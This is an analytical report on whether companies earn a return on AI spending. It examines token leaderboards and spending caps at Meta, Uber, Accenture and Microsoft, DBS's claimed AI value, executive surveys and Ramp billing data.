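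A company whose code is piling up for review could try a pilot that changes how it reviews code as well as how people write it. A pilot that adds AI to an unchanged process may make a useful tool look worthless. Better models could also remove some bottlenecks without any reorganisation. Demirer and colleagues expect the size of future gains to depend partly on whether AI can write code that needs less review.

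## Companies that capped AI spending and companies that report gains

In early 2026 several large employers counted how many tokens each employee used and encouraged staff to use more, a practice known in the industry as "tokenmaxxing". These employers were in effect rewarding people for spending money, whether or not it produced useful work. They come closest to what Hock Tan described in Singapore.

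### Meta's token ranking

A Meta employee built a ranking of coworkers by AI token use and called it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's AI model Claude. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reported that it tracked more than 85,000 employees and gave the top 250 users titles such as "Token Legend". The employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, including about 281 billion by the person in first place. Some staff left AI agents running for hours just to raise their totals.

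The employee took the ranking down in April, two days after the technology news site The Information revealed it. Meta said it had not asked for this. But it had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 and changed its performance reviews to offer the best performers very large bonuses. Employees can increase their token counts much more easily than they can demonstrate impact.

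Nobody outside Meta knows what the tokens cost. At the $5 per million tokens that Munis used, the top user's tokens would cost $1.4 million and the whole company's about $300 million. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, put the total at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, but added that Meta probably had a discount and might have paid $100 million or more. The estimates differ partly because providers charge more for the text a model generates than for the text it is given.

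The Pragmatic Engineer also published a complaint that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and that anyone who read their prompts could see this. A company learns nothing about AI from an agent that runs overnight to win a title, so that part of the bill was certainly wasted. But it fits Hock Tan's word "wasting" much better than his phrase "trying to understand", because it was not an experiment. The person in first place used less than half a percent of the total, and it is unknown how much of the rest was equally pointless.

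Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy AI use, saying his best engineer spends the equivalent of the engineer's own salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive. "It's like, this is easy money," he said. If he is right, Meta pays about twice as much for this engineer and gets at least five times the work. But Bosworth picked his best engineer, who would presumably stand out without AI, and he did not explain how he measured productivity.

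### Uber's budget and its cap

Uber encouraged its engineers to use Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and ranked teams by how much they used AI tools. It had about 5,000 engineers, according to the British engineering institution IET. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) reported that the company had spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools by about the end of April.

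That could mean engineers were wasting tokens to climb the ranking, or that the tools were more useful than Uber had expected. Willison (2026), a software developer, favoured a version of the second explanation in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*. He pointed out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Both explanations are probably partly true, since a ranking also encourages people to try a tool they then find useful.

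Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Willison calculated that an engineer who uses two tools can spend up to $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay package for Uber software engineers in the United States. An engineer who spends that much would have to save at least 11% of their working time for Uber to break even. Uber probably would not allow this much spending if it thought the tools were worthless.

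Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, was less sure about the benefit. In May he said it was very hard to connect the company's AI statistics to, for example, "25% more useful consumer features", and added, "That link is not there yet." Miami Herald's *Uber CEO, COO says AI spending not yet tied to measurable improvements* reports that 95% of Uber's engineers used AI tools every month, and that AI generated 70% of the code they committed. Macdonald allowed that Uber might be releasing more, but complained that he could not tell. This is the weaker sense of "cannot find any return", in which a company has not measured its gains. He also said Uber would have to start weighing the cost of tokens against the cost of staff, which it cannot do sensibly until it knows what the tokens produce.

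*After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that by August four times as many Uber employees were using frontier AI tools and the company was paying less per token. Its engineers had changed the default model settings and made better use of caching, in which the provider stores text that a model has already processed and charges less for using it again. Uber also began to show engineers how much their use cost. Although Uber had introduced its spending cap only months before, its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, wrote that costs had come down "not because we've restricted access".

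Naga did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing in total. If four times as many people each use the same number of tokens and the price per token halves, the bill doubles. Uber learned from overspending how to buy tokens more cheaply, but neither executive has shown that the company knows which uses are worth paying for.

### Accenture's $29

Accenture, a consulting firm that advises other companies on AI, has had trouble with its own AI bills. The remark about leaders still asking whether they were getting value for their spending came from an Accenture recording. 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* reported from the same recording that staff were using up tokens on trivial tasks such as turning PDFs into slides. "It's actually not our engineers that are driving the token consumption," said Justice Kwak, who leads the firm's strategy for AI agents. ITPro's *What we’re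 seeing right now is just rapid escalation* reported that Accenture had told some staff to stop, but 404 Media, which had obtained the recording, described a firm still working out how to discourage such use.

Using AI for a trivial task can be worthwhile, such as when a dollar's worth of tokens saves a consultant an hour of copying a document into slides. The waste comes from using an expensive model where a cheap one would do. *CFOs are hitting a 'cost wall' on AI* (Estrada, 2026) reports Accenture's estimate that only 10–20% of a company's tasks need a model at or near the frontier. Accenture built a system that sends each task to a suitable model, and its chief AI and data officer, Lan Guan, said this can cut costs to about a sixth of what they would be with only the top models. If a task saves $3 of work, cutting its token cost from $6 to $1 turns a $3 loss into a $2 gain.

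*Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal announcement that, from 1 October, Accenture would pay centrally for only $29 of Claude use per person per month. Employees who want more have to find a project or team to pay for it. Some had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month, including one who was using Claude Code to build a product for several clients. Staff on a premium plan get $250 a week, about 37 times as much over a month, but many employees are not on that plan.

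*AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) notes that Accenture told Forbes that reports of a "firm limit" were incorrect and that the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach. The announcement supports this, since employees can keep using AI beyond that amount if their project pays for it. The new rule could show Accenture where AI earns a return, because project leaders with a budget to protect have a reason to ask what the tokens are for. It will also discourage early experiments, which rarely have a client to bill, because an employee with an untested idea now has $29 a month to try it.

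### Microsoft's licences and an anonymous $500 million

In May Microsoft reportedly began cancelling most of its direct licences for Claude Code. This is the clearest case here of a company reversing an AI deployment, but Microsoft moved its engineers to another AI coding tool, GitHub Copilot CLI, made by its subsidiary GitHub. ITPro gave cost as the reason, and Microsoft also had an incentive to use its own product rather than pay a rival for a similar one. Microsoft later limited what its engineers could spend on AI tools, while telling them that it still wanted to be an "AI-first" company, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. The switch suggests that Microsoft did not think Claude Code was worth the extra money, but it is very little evidence about whether AI coding tools in general are worth their cost.

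The largest sum in these stories is also the least reliable. In late May an AI consultant claimed that a client had accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a single month because it had set no limits for its employees. Business Today (2026) relayed the story from the American news site Axios, and other outlets repeated it. The client is unnamed, so nobody can check the bill or what the company got for it. At $5 per million tokens, $500 million buys 100 trillion tokens, far more than Meta's workforce used in 30 days. Only a handful of companies could plausibly spend that much by accident. ProPakistani (2026) pointed out that Anthropic lets administrators set spending limits for each user and for the whole organisation. Even if the story is true, it describes a settings mistake and is not evidence about the return on AI.

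### What a cap shows

Other companies have also introduced limits, in very different forms. The research firm SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 business customers, and *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes several of their policies without naming the companies.

| Company | Limit on AI spending | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | $1,500 per employee a month for each coding tool | Employees can ask for more |
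| Accenture | $29 per employee a month from central funds | A project or team pays |
| US aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 per employee a month | Employees can ask for more |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 a month for junior staff, $1,600–$4,000 for senior staff | A manager talks to the employee |
| US airline | A share of the revenue a project should bring in | Tokens compete with travel and contractors for the same money |

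The airline's rule is the only one in the table that ties spending to an expected return. The others limit the bill but leave people to judge the return. At the aerospace manufacturer, some of the heaviest users spent their $250 in four days, but a manager cannot tell from the limit whether they were the most wasteful employees or the most productive.

The same problem arises at Accenture, where 19% of the users of one AI tool accounted for about 80% of the spending. On average, these users spent about 17 times as much as the others. A low limit for everyone would affect almost no one else.

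A company can have good reason to cap spending on a tool that earns a high return. Suppose the first $500 a month that an employee spends on tokens saves work worth $2,000, the next $500 saves $600, and a third $500 saves only $200. Without a cap, the company spends $1,500 to save $2,800, an ROI of 87%. With a $1,000 cap, it saves $2,600, an ROI of 160%. The cap shows only that the last few hundred dollars were a bad buy, while Hock Tan's claim is about the whole bill.

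A company's other decisions at the time of a cap often show more about how it values AI than the cap does. Uber's cap looks like ordinary cost control, because the company also quadrupled the number of people using its tools. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* drew on leaks from Amazon, Adobe, Atlassian and other companies, one of which had seen its AI spending triple to more than $15 million a month. They were asking staff to use less powerful models rather than to stop using AI, so they evidently thought that at least some of the work was worth doing with it.

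### The S$1 billion that DBS reports

DBS, the bank whose chief executive moderated the panel in Singapore, estimated in the *CIO statement* in its annual report that the economic value of its "data analytics and AI/ML initiatives" in 2025 was about 1 billion Singapore dollars. ML stands for machine learning, the wider family of methods in which software learns from data. The bank was running more than 2,000 models for over 430 uses.

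The total grew from S$370 million in 2023, according to Forrester's *DBS Bank’s Billion-Dollar AI Dream*, to S$750 million in 2024, according to FCC Singapore, a chamber of commerce that publishes company news.

DBS gets its figure by comparing customers who were offered an AI-driven service with a control group who were not. Suppose the bank sends AI-generated investment suggestions to 10,000 customers and withholds them from 10,000 similar ones. If the first group brings in S$5 million in fees and the second S$4 million, the suggestions would be worth S$1 million. According to Forrester, the total includes extra revenue, lower costs and avoided losses.

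The bank's chief data officer, Nimish Panchmatia, called the method "transparent and auditable" in Global Finance's *DBS’s Nimish Panchmatia*. But a figure that someone could audit is not the same as one that someone has audited, and the published descriptions leave several things open:

- DBS has not explained how it chooses the two groups. If it offers AI services first to its most active customers, they would bring in more money with or without the AI.
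- A control group of customers is of little use for measuring savings in the back office, where the bank must need some other comparison.
- Adding up hundreds of uses can count the same gain twice. If a customer buys a fund only because one model suggested it and another prompted a banker to call, a separate test of each model would credit it with the whole sale.
- The bank does not set a cost against the S$1 billion, so nobody outside can calculate an ROI.

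DBS also had a target. In 2022 its then chief information officer hoped to reach S$1 billion within five years, and the bank did so in three. People choosing between two reasonable ways of counting may well prefer the one that helps them meet their target.

S$1 billion is about 4% of the S$22.9 billion in total income that DBS (2026) reported for 2025, and nearly 8% of its pre-tax profit. That would be a substantial gain, but readers cannot confirm it from the accounts. DBS's *CFO statement* reports that expenses rose by 4% and costs stayed at 40% of income. The bank credited automation and generative AI with containing its need for staff, however, so costs might have risen faster without AI. Interest rates also fell sharply during the year, which would have hidden a gain of this size in the bank's income.

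The figure is also a poor match for Hock Tan's claim because it covers more than generative AI. Google Cloud attributed it to a mix of traditional machine learning and AI applications. A traditional model that predicts loan repayment, for example, uses no tokens. DBS uses generative AI to screen news about its clients and answer business customers' questions, among other things, but it does not report how much of the S$1 billion comes from these tools.

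In August, DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, said AI was starting to add to fee income by helping bankers come up with ideas for their clients, which led to more transactions, according to CNA's *DBS CEO says AI is beginning to contribute to fee income growth* (2026). She also gave a reason why other companies might gain less. On the day of the panel, AsiaOne's *'AI lipstick' won't work* (2026) reported her view that firms must redesign how they work. DBS has been rebuilding whole operations around AI instead of adding tools to existing procedures, according to Computer Weekly's *DBS rewires operating models for AI reasoning era*. This fits the theory that gains depend on reorganisation, though DBS is also likely to recommend reorganisation because it has paid for its own.

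### Smaller gains at other companies

Other reported gains from 2026 are narrower, and none comes from audited accounts. A recruiter at Amazon told SemiAnalysis that finding a principal engineer and placing them in a team used to take six to nine months, and takes half as long now that AI takes interview notes and writes reports. This gain is clearly defined, and filling an important post three or four months sooner is valuable to a company. But Amazon had also been laying people off, which may have changed how many engineers were looking for a new post and how many posts were open. An employee of a data company told SemiAnalysis that a week's work now takes a few hours, but did not say how the saved time was used.

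Guan described a retailer that tested an AI system for recommending products in a handful of stores. Sales were rising, but the monthly cloud bill ran into millions of dollars, mostly because of tokens. If the bill were $3 million and the retailer kept 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, the system would have to add $10 million in monthly sales to cover its cost, which is a lot for a few stores. But the retailer discovered the high cost in a pilot, before it had put the system into every store.

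The evidence on Amazon is mixed. One of its recruiters works twice as fast with AI, but there have also been leaks about runaway costs, and the company has reportedly taken down its token leaderboard. The evidence on Meta includes its overnight agents and Bosworth's engineer. Large companies use AI for hundreds of purposes, so a single verdict on whether one of them "finds a return" combines uses with very high returns and uses with none.

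### Who tells these stories

The public learned most of the bad news from leaks and most of the good news from executives. Ordinary results, such as spending $200 a month on AI that saves a little time, are missing from both because they don't interest journalists or conference audiences. Huang and colleagues think the Meta and Uber stories in particular are unrepresentative. Chance also produces success stories. If a thousand companies bought AI and it made no difference to any of them, dozens would still have an unusually good year afterwards, and some of their executives would credit the AI.

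Many of the people and companies supplying the evidence have a stake in AI spending. Kwak reportedly told colleagues that rising token bills were a chance for Accenture to sell its services to clients, and Guan's account of the retailer came with the launch of a report on the same problem. SemiAnalysis, which expects AI spending to keep growing, sells forecasts of it to investors. The Accenture employees who complained about the $29 were about to lose something they liked. These interests affect which facts they chose to pass on, though they don't make those facts wrong.

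Of these companies, only DBS has published a comparison with similar people or teams who didn't use the AI. Uber could make one from its own records by comparing engineers who were spending well over $1,500 a month on a tool and had to cut back after the cap with engineers who never came near the limit. If the heavy spenders' useful output fell relative to the others' once the cap took effect, the extra tokens had been contributing to that output; otherwise, Uber was right to stop paying for them.

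## What executives and employees report in surveys

Surveys collect answers to the same question from hundreds or thousands of companies, so they are a better test of Hock Tan's claim about "most companies" than stories about Uber or DBS. In one 2026 survey, 98% of senior leaders reported a positive return on AI, while in another, 56% of chief executives reported no significant financial benefit. Much of the difference comes from what each survey counted as a return.

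### McKinsey's 80% and 37%

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the survey that Fortune cited alongside Hock Tan's remarks. The consultancy McKinsey, where all three authors work, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online between 4 May and 8 June and weighted their answers by each country's contribution to world GDP. Thirty-six percent of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

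Among respondents who use AI in their own work, 80% said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents thought AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), about the same as in 2025. About 6%, also unchanged, were "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its value "significant". The 80% and 37% figures can both be right because saved time does not always increase profit.

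Journalists have not always reported the 37% accurately. Nusca's newsletter gave it as the share reporting a contribution to EBITDA rather than EBIT. Unlike EBIT, EBITDA does not deduct depreciation and amortisation, the charges that spread the cost of equipment and other assets over several years, so buying AI servers lowers a company's EBIT but not its EBITDA. *The companies getting the most from AI* (Estrada, 2026) used the right measure but described the impact as "meaningful", although McKinsey had counted any contribution, however small. ITPro's *A striking finding this year* (2026) reported the same unchanged figure under a headline saying that AI was "finally paying off".

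### What the other 63% might have found

While 37% of respondents reported a gain, the other 63% presumably include people who did not know as well as people who saw no effect, so 63% is probably too high a figure for companies that found no return. Tinkoff and colleagues do not say how many respondents were in each group. If more than 26 of the 63 percentage points were people who did not know, then most of the respondents with an opinion reported a gain. Those with an opinion were also estimating, because company accounts do not list profit earned through AI separately.

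Some respondents who saw no effect on company-wide EBIT still reported financial gains in particular functions. Among respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had cut that unit's costs in the past year. The share was 38% in service operations and 25% in knowledge management. Most of the savings were modest. In supply chain management, respondents reporting cuts of 10% or less made up 28 of the 41 percentage points.

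A saving of that size can easily go unnoticed in a company's total profit. Suppose a company earns $100 million in EBIT and spends $30 million a year on supply chain management. If AI cuts that spending by 5%, the company saves $1.5 million, or 1.5% of its EBIT. A small change in fuel prices could hide the saving, and a manager in another department would probably never hear of it.

Respondents may also have overlooked some savings. Nearly a third (32%) said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. This saves money if building and maintaining the software costs less than the licence, but few people would think to count an avoided purchase as a contribution to EBIT.

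The 37% could also be too high. EBIT is what remains after operating costs, so respondents should have subtracted the cost of tokens and staff time from whatever AI brought in. Someone who remembered a successful sales campaign but forgot its cost could have reported a contribution that did not exist. The figure is consistent with Hock Tan's claim that most companies cannot find a return, but it is too rough to confirm it.

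### Is most of the spending experimental?

McKinsey also asked how far organisations had got with AI. The table shows the answers for those that use it.

| Stage | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenting | 32% | 22% |
| Piloting | 30% | 34% |
| Scaling | 38% | 44% |

In 2026, 56% of organisations that use AI had not got beyond experiments and pilots. If Hock Tan meant that most companies are still experimenting, this figure narrowly supports him.

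The figures suggest that most AI spending is not experimental, contrary to Tan's claim. If every company spent the same amount, those scaling AI would account for 44% of the total. They would account for more than half if they spent, on average, over about 1.3 times as much as the others. The actual ratio is probably much higher, because a company that gives AI to its whole staff usually pays more than one that is trying it out on fifty people. Large companies are also more likely to be scaling AI. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 54% were doing so, compared with a third of smaller ones.

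However, a company that is scaling one tool may still be experimenting with another. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots, but only about two in ten were scaling AI agents across the organisation, and a similar share were scaling coding agents. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, so a company could have finished its chatbot trials and still be spending most of its token budget on trials of agents. The survey did not cover how companies divided their spending between tools, so it cannot show whether this is happening.

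The changes since 2025 also bear on Hock Tan's harshest claim, that the experiments teach companies nothing. The share of organisations that were only experimenting fell by 10 percentage points in a year, and the share that were scaling rose by 6. Companies are evidently moving on from their first trials, but they may be doing so because their competitors are, and the share reporting any effect on EBIT did not rise with the share that were scaling. McKinsey used the 552 respondents who answered in both years to check its figures on jobs. It could also use their answers to find out whether the organisations that were experimenting in 2025 had found a return by 2026.

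### Cost limits at the most successful companies

One in five respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI, and 60% expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year. An organisation that does both probably does not consider its AI spending a waste overall, though it may think some of the money is wasted.

High performers ran into cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as other respondents, while the two groups reported limits on other AI tools about equally often. The coding-agent result fits the example of Uber, which capped spending on coding tools while the number of people using them grew. Companies that get nothing from coding agents have little reason to use them enough to reach a cost limit.

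The survey had only 92 high performers, and about 18% of them, or roughly 17 people, reported limits on coding agents. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 26%. Even 10% would be higher than the share among other respondents, so the difference is probably real, but the "three times" figure is imprecise.

Other surveys suggest that companies respond to what they learn about costs. KPMG's *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026) covered more than 2,000 business leaders in 20 countries. *CEOs stung by surprise costs begin scaling back AI initiatives*, an article on the survey, reports that nearly half of organisations had rescheduled AI projects when the costs outweighed the expected value. These companies had started projects that were not worth their cost, as Hock Tan said, but they noticed and changed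 their plans.

### What other surveys found

The consultancy PwC asked 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries about AI between 30 September and 10 November 2025. In PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026), 12% said AI had brought both higher revenue and lower costs, 33% reported one or the other, and 56% had seen no significant financial benefit. These figures add up to about 100%, so the 33% must exclude the 12%, and about 44% of chief executives reported a gain. Costs had risen at 22% of companies, according to Search Engine Journal's *56% Of CEOs Report No Revenue Gains From AI*.

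PwC's 56% figure is the clearest support for Hock Tan's claim in any of the surveys, because it is a direct count of companies that saw no benefit. But PwC asked the question almost a year before he spoke. It also counted only changes of 2% or more, Search Engine Journal reported, so the 56% includes companies with smaller gains.

EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026) gives the opposite impression. EY, another consultancy, commissioned a survey of 534 American leaders at senior vice president level or above, which ran from 24 April to 17 May. Among those whose organisations were investing in AI, 98% reported a positive ROI, but only 64% said their organisation actively monitored its token use and had a clear budget for it. At least a third therefore reported a positive return from a company without such controls.

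EY also found that token costs had led 98% of organisations using token-based tools to reconsider their approach. More were considering a wider rollout (37%) than a narrower one (15%). TechInformed's *Token costs change how companies spend on AI* cautioned that the published results do not establish that token costs caused companies' decisions about building or buying software. Companies might likewise have planned the wider rollouts regardless of token costs.

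For *Pulse of Change* (2026), Accenture surveyed 3,000 senior executives between April and June, all at organisations with more than $500 million in revenue. When asked how much measurable value they had got from AI, 23% chose "widespread, sustained" value, down from 32% earlier in the year. CIO Dive (2026) explained this as value that a company could report to its board, and noted that most companies were seeing some positive effect. The 23% therefore leaves out companies with more limited returns.

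A fall of nine percentage points within months is harder to explain. AI tools were improving over this period, so companies probably weren't getting much less useful work out of them. Rising token bills may have offset some of the gains, or executives may have become stricter about what they call "sustained". Muqsit Ashraf, an Accenture executive, told CIO Dive that companies were trying to use AI in as many places as possible instead of choosing where to use it, which is close to Tan's complaint.

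The most favourable university survey came out on 13 October, the day after the panel in Singapore. *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school and the market research firm GBK Collective, covered 1,416 leaders and employees at large American companies. Among the leaders, who ranged from managers to chief executives, 80% reported a positive ROI, but only 28% called it strongly positive.

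The study found that 50% reported a strong ROI at companies that had settled on a single approved AI platform, compared with 9% at companies that were still experimenting. This is consistent with Hock Tan's claim, but it does not show that experiments are a waste. Companies stop experimenting once they find a tool that works, so those still experimenting will include most of the companies that have not found one.

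### How the question changes the answer

A survey that sets a higher threshold for a return will almost always find a smaller share of respondents reporting one. The consultancy Oliver Wyman and the New York Stock Exchange asked about savings or revenue gains of at least 10% in 2025, and 17% of companies with $1 billion or more in revenue reported either, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). The table orders the surveys by the share of respondents reporting a return.

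| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a return | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, 2026 | US senior vice presidents and above | Any positive ROI | 98% |
| Wharton and GBK Collective, 2026 | US managers and executives | Any positive ROI | 80% |
| PwC, late 2025 | Chief executives worldwide | Higher revenue or lower costs, by 2% or more | about 44% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Staff at all levels worldwide | Any contribution to EBIT | 37% |
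| Wharton and GBK Collective, 2026 | US managers and executives | Strongly positive ROI | 28% |
| Accenture, 2026 | Senior executives at large organisations in 20 countries | Widespread, sustained value | 23% |
| Oliver Wyman, 2025 | Companies with $1 billion or more in revenue | Savings or revenue gain of 10% or more | 17% |
| PwC, late 2025 | Chief executives worldwide | Higher revenue and lower costs | 12% |
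| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Staff at all levels worldwide | At least 5% of EBIT and "significant" value | 6% |

The same company can appear at both ends of this table. Suppose it has revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million, so its EBIT is $10 million. AI then reduces its total costs by a net 1%, including what it spends on AI. EBIT rises by $900,000 to $10.9 million, about 8% of which comes from AI. If the company's executives call that significant, McKinsey would count them among its 6% of high performers, but PwC would record no change because a 1% cost reduction is below its threshold.

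The wording of a question can also make favourable or unfavourable answers more likely. In May 2026, two months before EY published its 98% figure, the employment services company G-P announced that 73% of executives found their ROI "underwhelming", in *73% of executives report underwhelming AI ROI, survey finds* (2026). Fair Play Talks (2026) gave the G-P survey's sample as 2,850 business leaders. The two results do not conflict, since a return can be both positive and underwhelming. EY got a less favourable result in 2025, when it asked 975 executives at large companies how AI compared with their expectations. Revenue growth and cost savings were both below expectations, according to The Star's *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025).

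The surveys differ in geography as well as wording. EY and Wharton surveyed only Americans, while PwC and McKinsey surveyed people all over the world, so their results may differ partly because American companies are doing better with AI. But the 80% and the 28% in the Wharton study come from the same leaders, so the word "strongly" alone accounts for that gap of 52 percentage points.

Hock Tan said companies "cannot find any return on investment". Taken literally, this conflicts with the EY and Wharton surveys, which asked about any return and found that large majorities reported one. PwC and McKinsey asked about revenue, costs and profit, and most respondents did not report a gain. Tan is therefore wrong about what American executives believe, but he may well be right that most companies worldwide cannot show a return in their accounts.

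### MIT's 95%

The best-known figure on this subject dates from August 2025, when many news outlets reported that 95% of companies were getting no return on generative AI. It came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

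The 95% figure covers only tools built or bought for a specific task. It leaves out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40% of organisations had deployed. The researchers estimated that 60% of organisations had looked into task-specific tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. About one in four of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, which is a respectable rate for an experiment.

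The sample was small, and people who attend conferences on a subject are not typical of business leaders. Whether a result was "marked and lasting" was also a matter of opinion, since the researchers relied on what users and executives told them. NANDA had an interest in the conclusion, because the report recommended AI agents that learn and remember, the kind of system NANDA's infrastructure would serve.

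Two months later, the 2025 edition of the Wharton study found that three in four leaders reported positive returns. *Enterprise AI adoption grows as leaders demand measurable returns*, an article on Techstrong.ai, called this "a strong rebuke" to the MIT study. The comparison is weak because Wharton asked leaders for their opinions of all their spending on generative AI, while the MIT figure covers the results of one kind of tool. The 2026 surveys are stronger evidence against the MIT study. None of them found that anything like 95% of companies get no return, and the only figure close to MIT's 5% is McKinsey's 6%, which counts companies with a large return.

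### Who answers, and what they know

Senior people dominate most of these surveys. Of the 1,490 people who told McKinsey how AI affected their own work, 72% were executives or senior managers. They know more than junior employees about the company's profit but less about how people use the tools. In the Wharton study, 73% of leaders said AI had significantly changed how their company works, compared with 58% of entry- and mid-level employees. The gap was wider on training, where 78% of leaders thought employees received enough but only 56% of those employees agreed.

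In the McKinsey survey, between 76% and 81% of AI users at every level of seniority said the technology had made them more productive, as did 81% of employees in Accenture's survey. But 47% of middle managers and ordinary staff also reported a strain, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of more senior respondents.

All of these people were relying on memory, and most had probably never timed their work without AI. They also all use AI at work, which many employees do not. Estrada reported a finding by the polling company Gallup that 52% of American employees use AI in their jobs at least to some degree and 15% use it daily. If 80% of that 52% are more productive, that is only about two in five employees.

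Executives also tend to expect too much of AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14% said it had. In 2025, 35% of leaders told EY they expected their organisation to be spending $10 million or more on AI by the spring of 2026, but only 23% were. The 60% who told McKinsey they would invest more next year may also be too optimistic.

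The consultancies have services to sell, and the result that suits them best is that a few companies earn a great deal from AI while the rest are doing something wrong. Nobody would hire a consultant to introduce AI if it were useless, or need one if every company were already doing well with it. McKinsey, with its 6%, PwC, with its 12%, and Accenture, with its 23%, all report roughly this result. Each recommends the kind of changes it helps clients make, and EY advertises a "business reinvention strategic accelerator" on the page that presents its survey, *The reckoning over AI cost and value has begun*. The consultancies chose the thresholds and headlines, though there is no sign that any of them invented its numbers.

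The practices they recommend may also be effects of high performance rather than causes. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But high performers were also twice as likely to have a defined process for measuring what AI achieves. To count as a high performer, a respondent has to attribute at least 5% of profit to AI. That is much easier at a company that measures AI's results, so some of the other 94% may be earning just as much from AI without knowing it.

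Many companies do not know what they are spending on AI. In June, KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reported that only 26% of organisations could see in real time what it costs them to run AI at scale. According to TechInformed, people who manage technology spending most often complained that they had trouble seeing AI costs, assigning them to the right department and working out the value. Accenture's Lan Guan told Estrada that finance chiefs at large companies receive a bill and cannot tell which teams or products ran it up. Executives in that position are largely guessing when they report positive or underwhelming returns in surveys.

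## What bills and usage records show

Bills record what a company paid for AI rather than what its executives believe about the spending. Ramp, an American provider of corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes anonymised data on its customers' AI spending. According to TechInformed, the data cover subscriptions to chatbots and coding agents, tokens and rented computing power. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, puts the sample at more than 85,000 American businesses and cautions that observing a payment is different from measuring its return.

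### The typical company spends very little

In June 2026 Huang and colleagues reported that the median Ramp customer spent about $136 a year per employee on AI. Customers at the 90th percentile spent about $7,300, and those at the 99th almost $90,000. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives monthly figures for October, which the table shows multiplied by twelve.

| Ramp customers | Yearly AI spending per employee, reported in June | October's spending × 12 |
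|---|---|---|
| Median | $136 | about $200 |
| Top 10% | $7,300 | about $9,600 |
| Top 1% | almost $90,000 | about $122,000 |

October's median was $16.32 per employee a month. That is less than the price of a standard seat on Anthropic's team plan, which costs at least $20 a month according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. An employee who costs $15,000 a month would cover the $16.32 by saving about 11 minutes a month, leaving aside integration and checking. A company spending this little can't be losing much, though it may well be unable to find a return.

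Companies outside Ramp's sample probably spend even less, since Huang and colleagues describe its customers as unusually keen on technology. They estimate that the median Fortune 500 company spends well below $100 per employee a year. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) estimated that 50.4% of American businesses were paying for AI in March, and also included a US government estimate of 18.9%. If the government estimate is closer to the truth, the typical American company buys no AI.

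Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. If 1,000 companies spent a total of $10 million on AI in those proportions, ten would spend $800,000 each and the other 990 about $2,000 each. If the 990 got nothing for their money, Hock Tan would be right about 99% of companies, but they would have wasted only $2 million. If instead the ten got nothing, he would be wrong about most companies, but the labs could lose most of their revenue. His worry about whether the boom can last is therefore mainly about the ten, even though his remark was about "most companies."

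### What the heaviest spenders buy

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Huang and colleagues estimated in June that coding brought in over 70% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue. That may be a little high, because they also estimated that businesses provided 60% of OpenAI's revenue and at least 90% of Anthropic's. If the two labs were the same size, businesses would provide 75% of the total, and coding would have to make up more than nine-tenths of business revenue, unless the estimate includes programmers who pay for their own use. Coding is still clearly most of the spending, so whether most of the money earns a return depends largely on software development, where Demirer and colleagues found a much larger increase in code than in releases.

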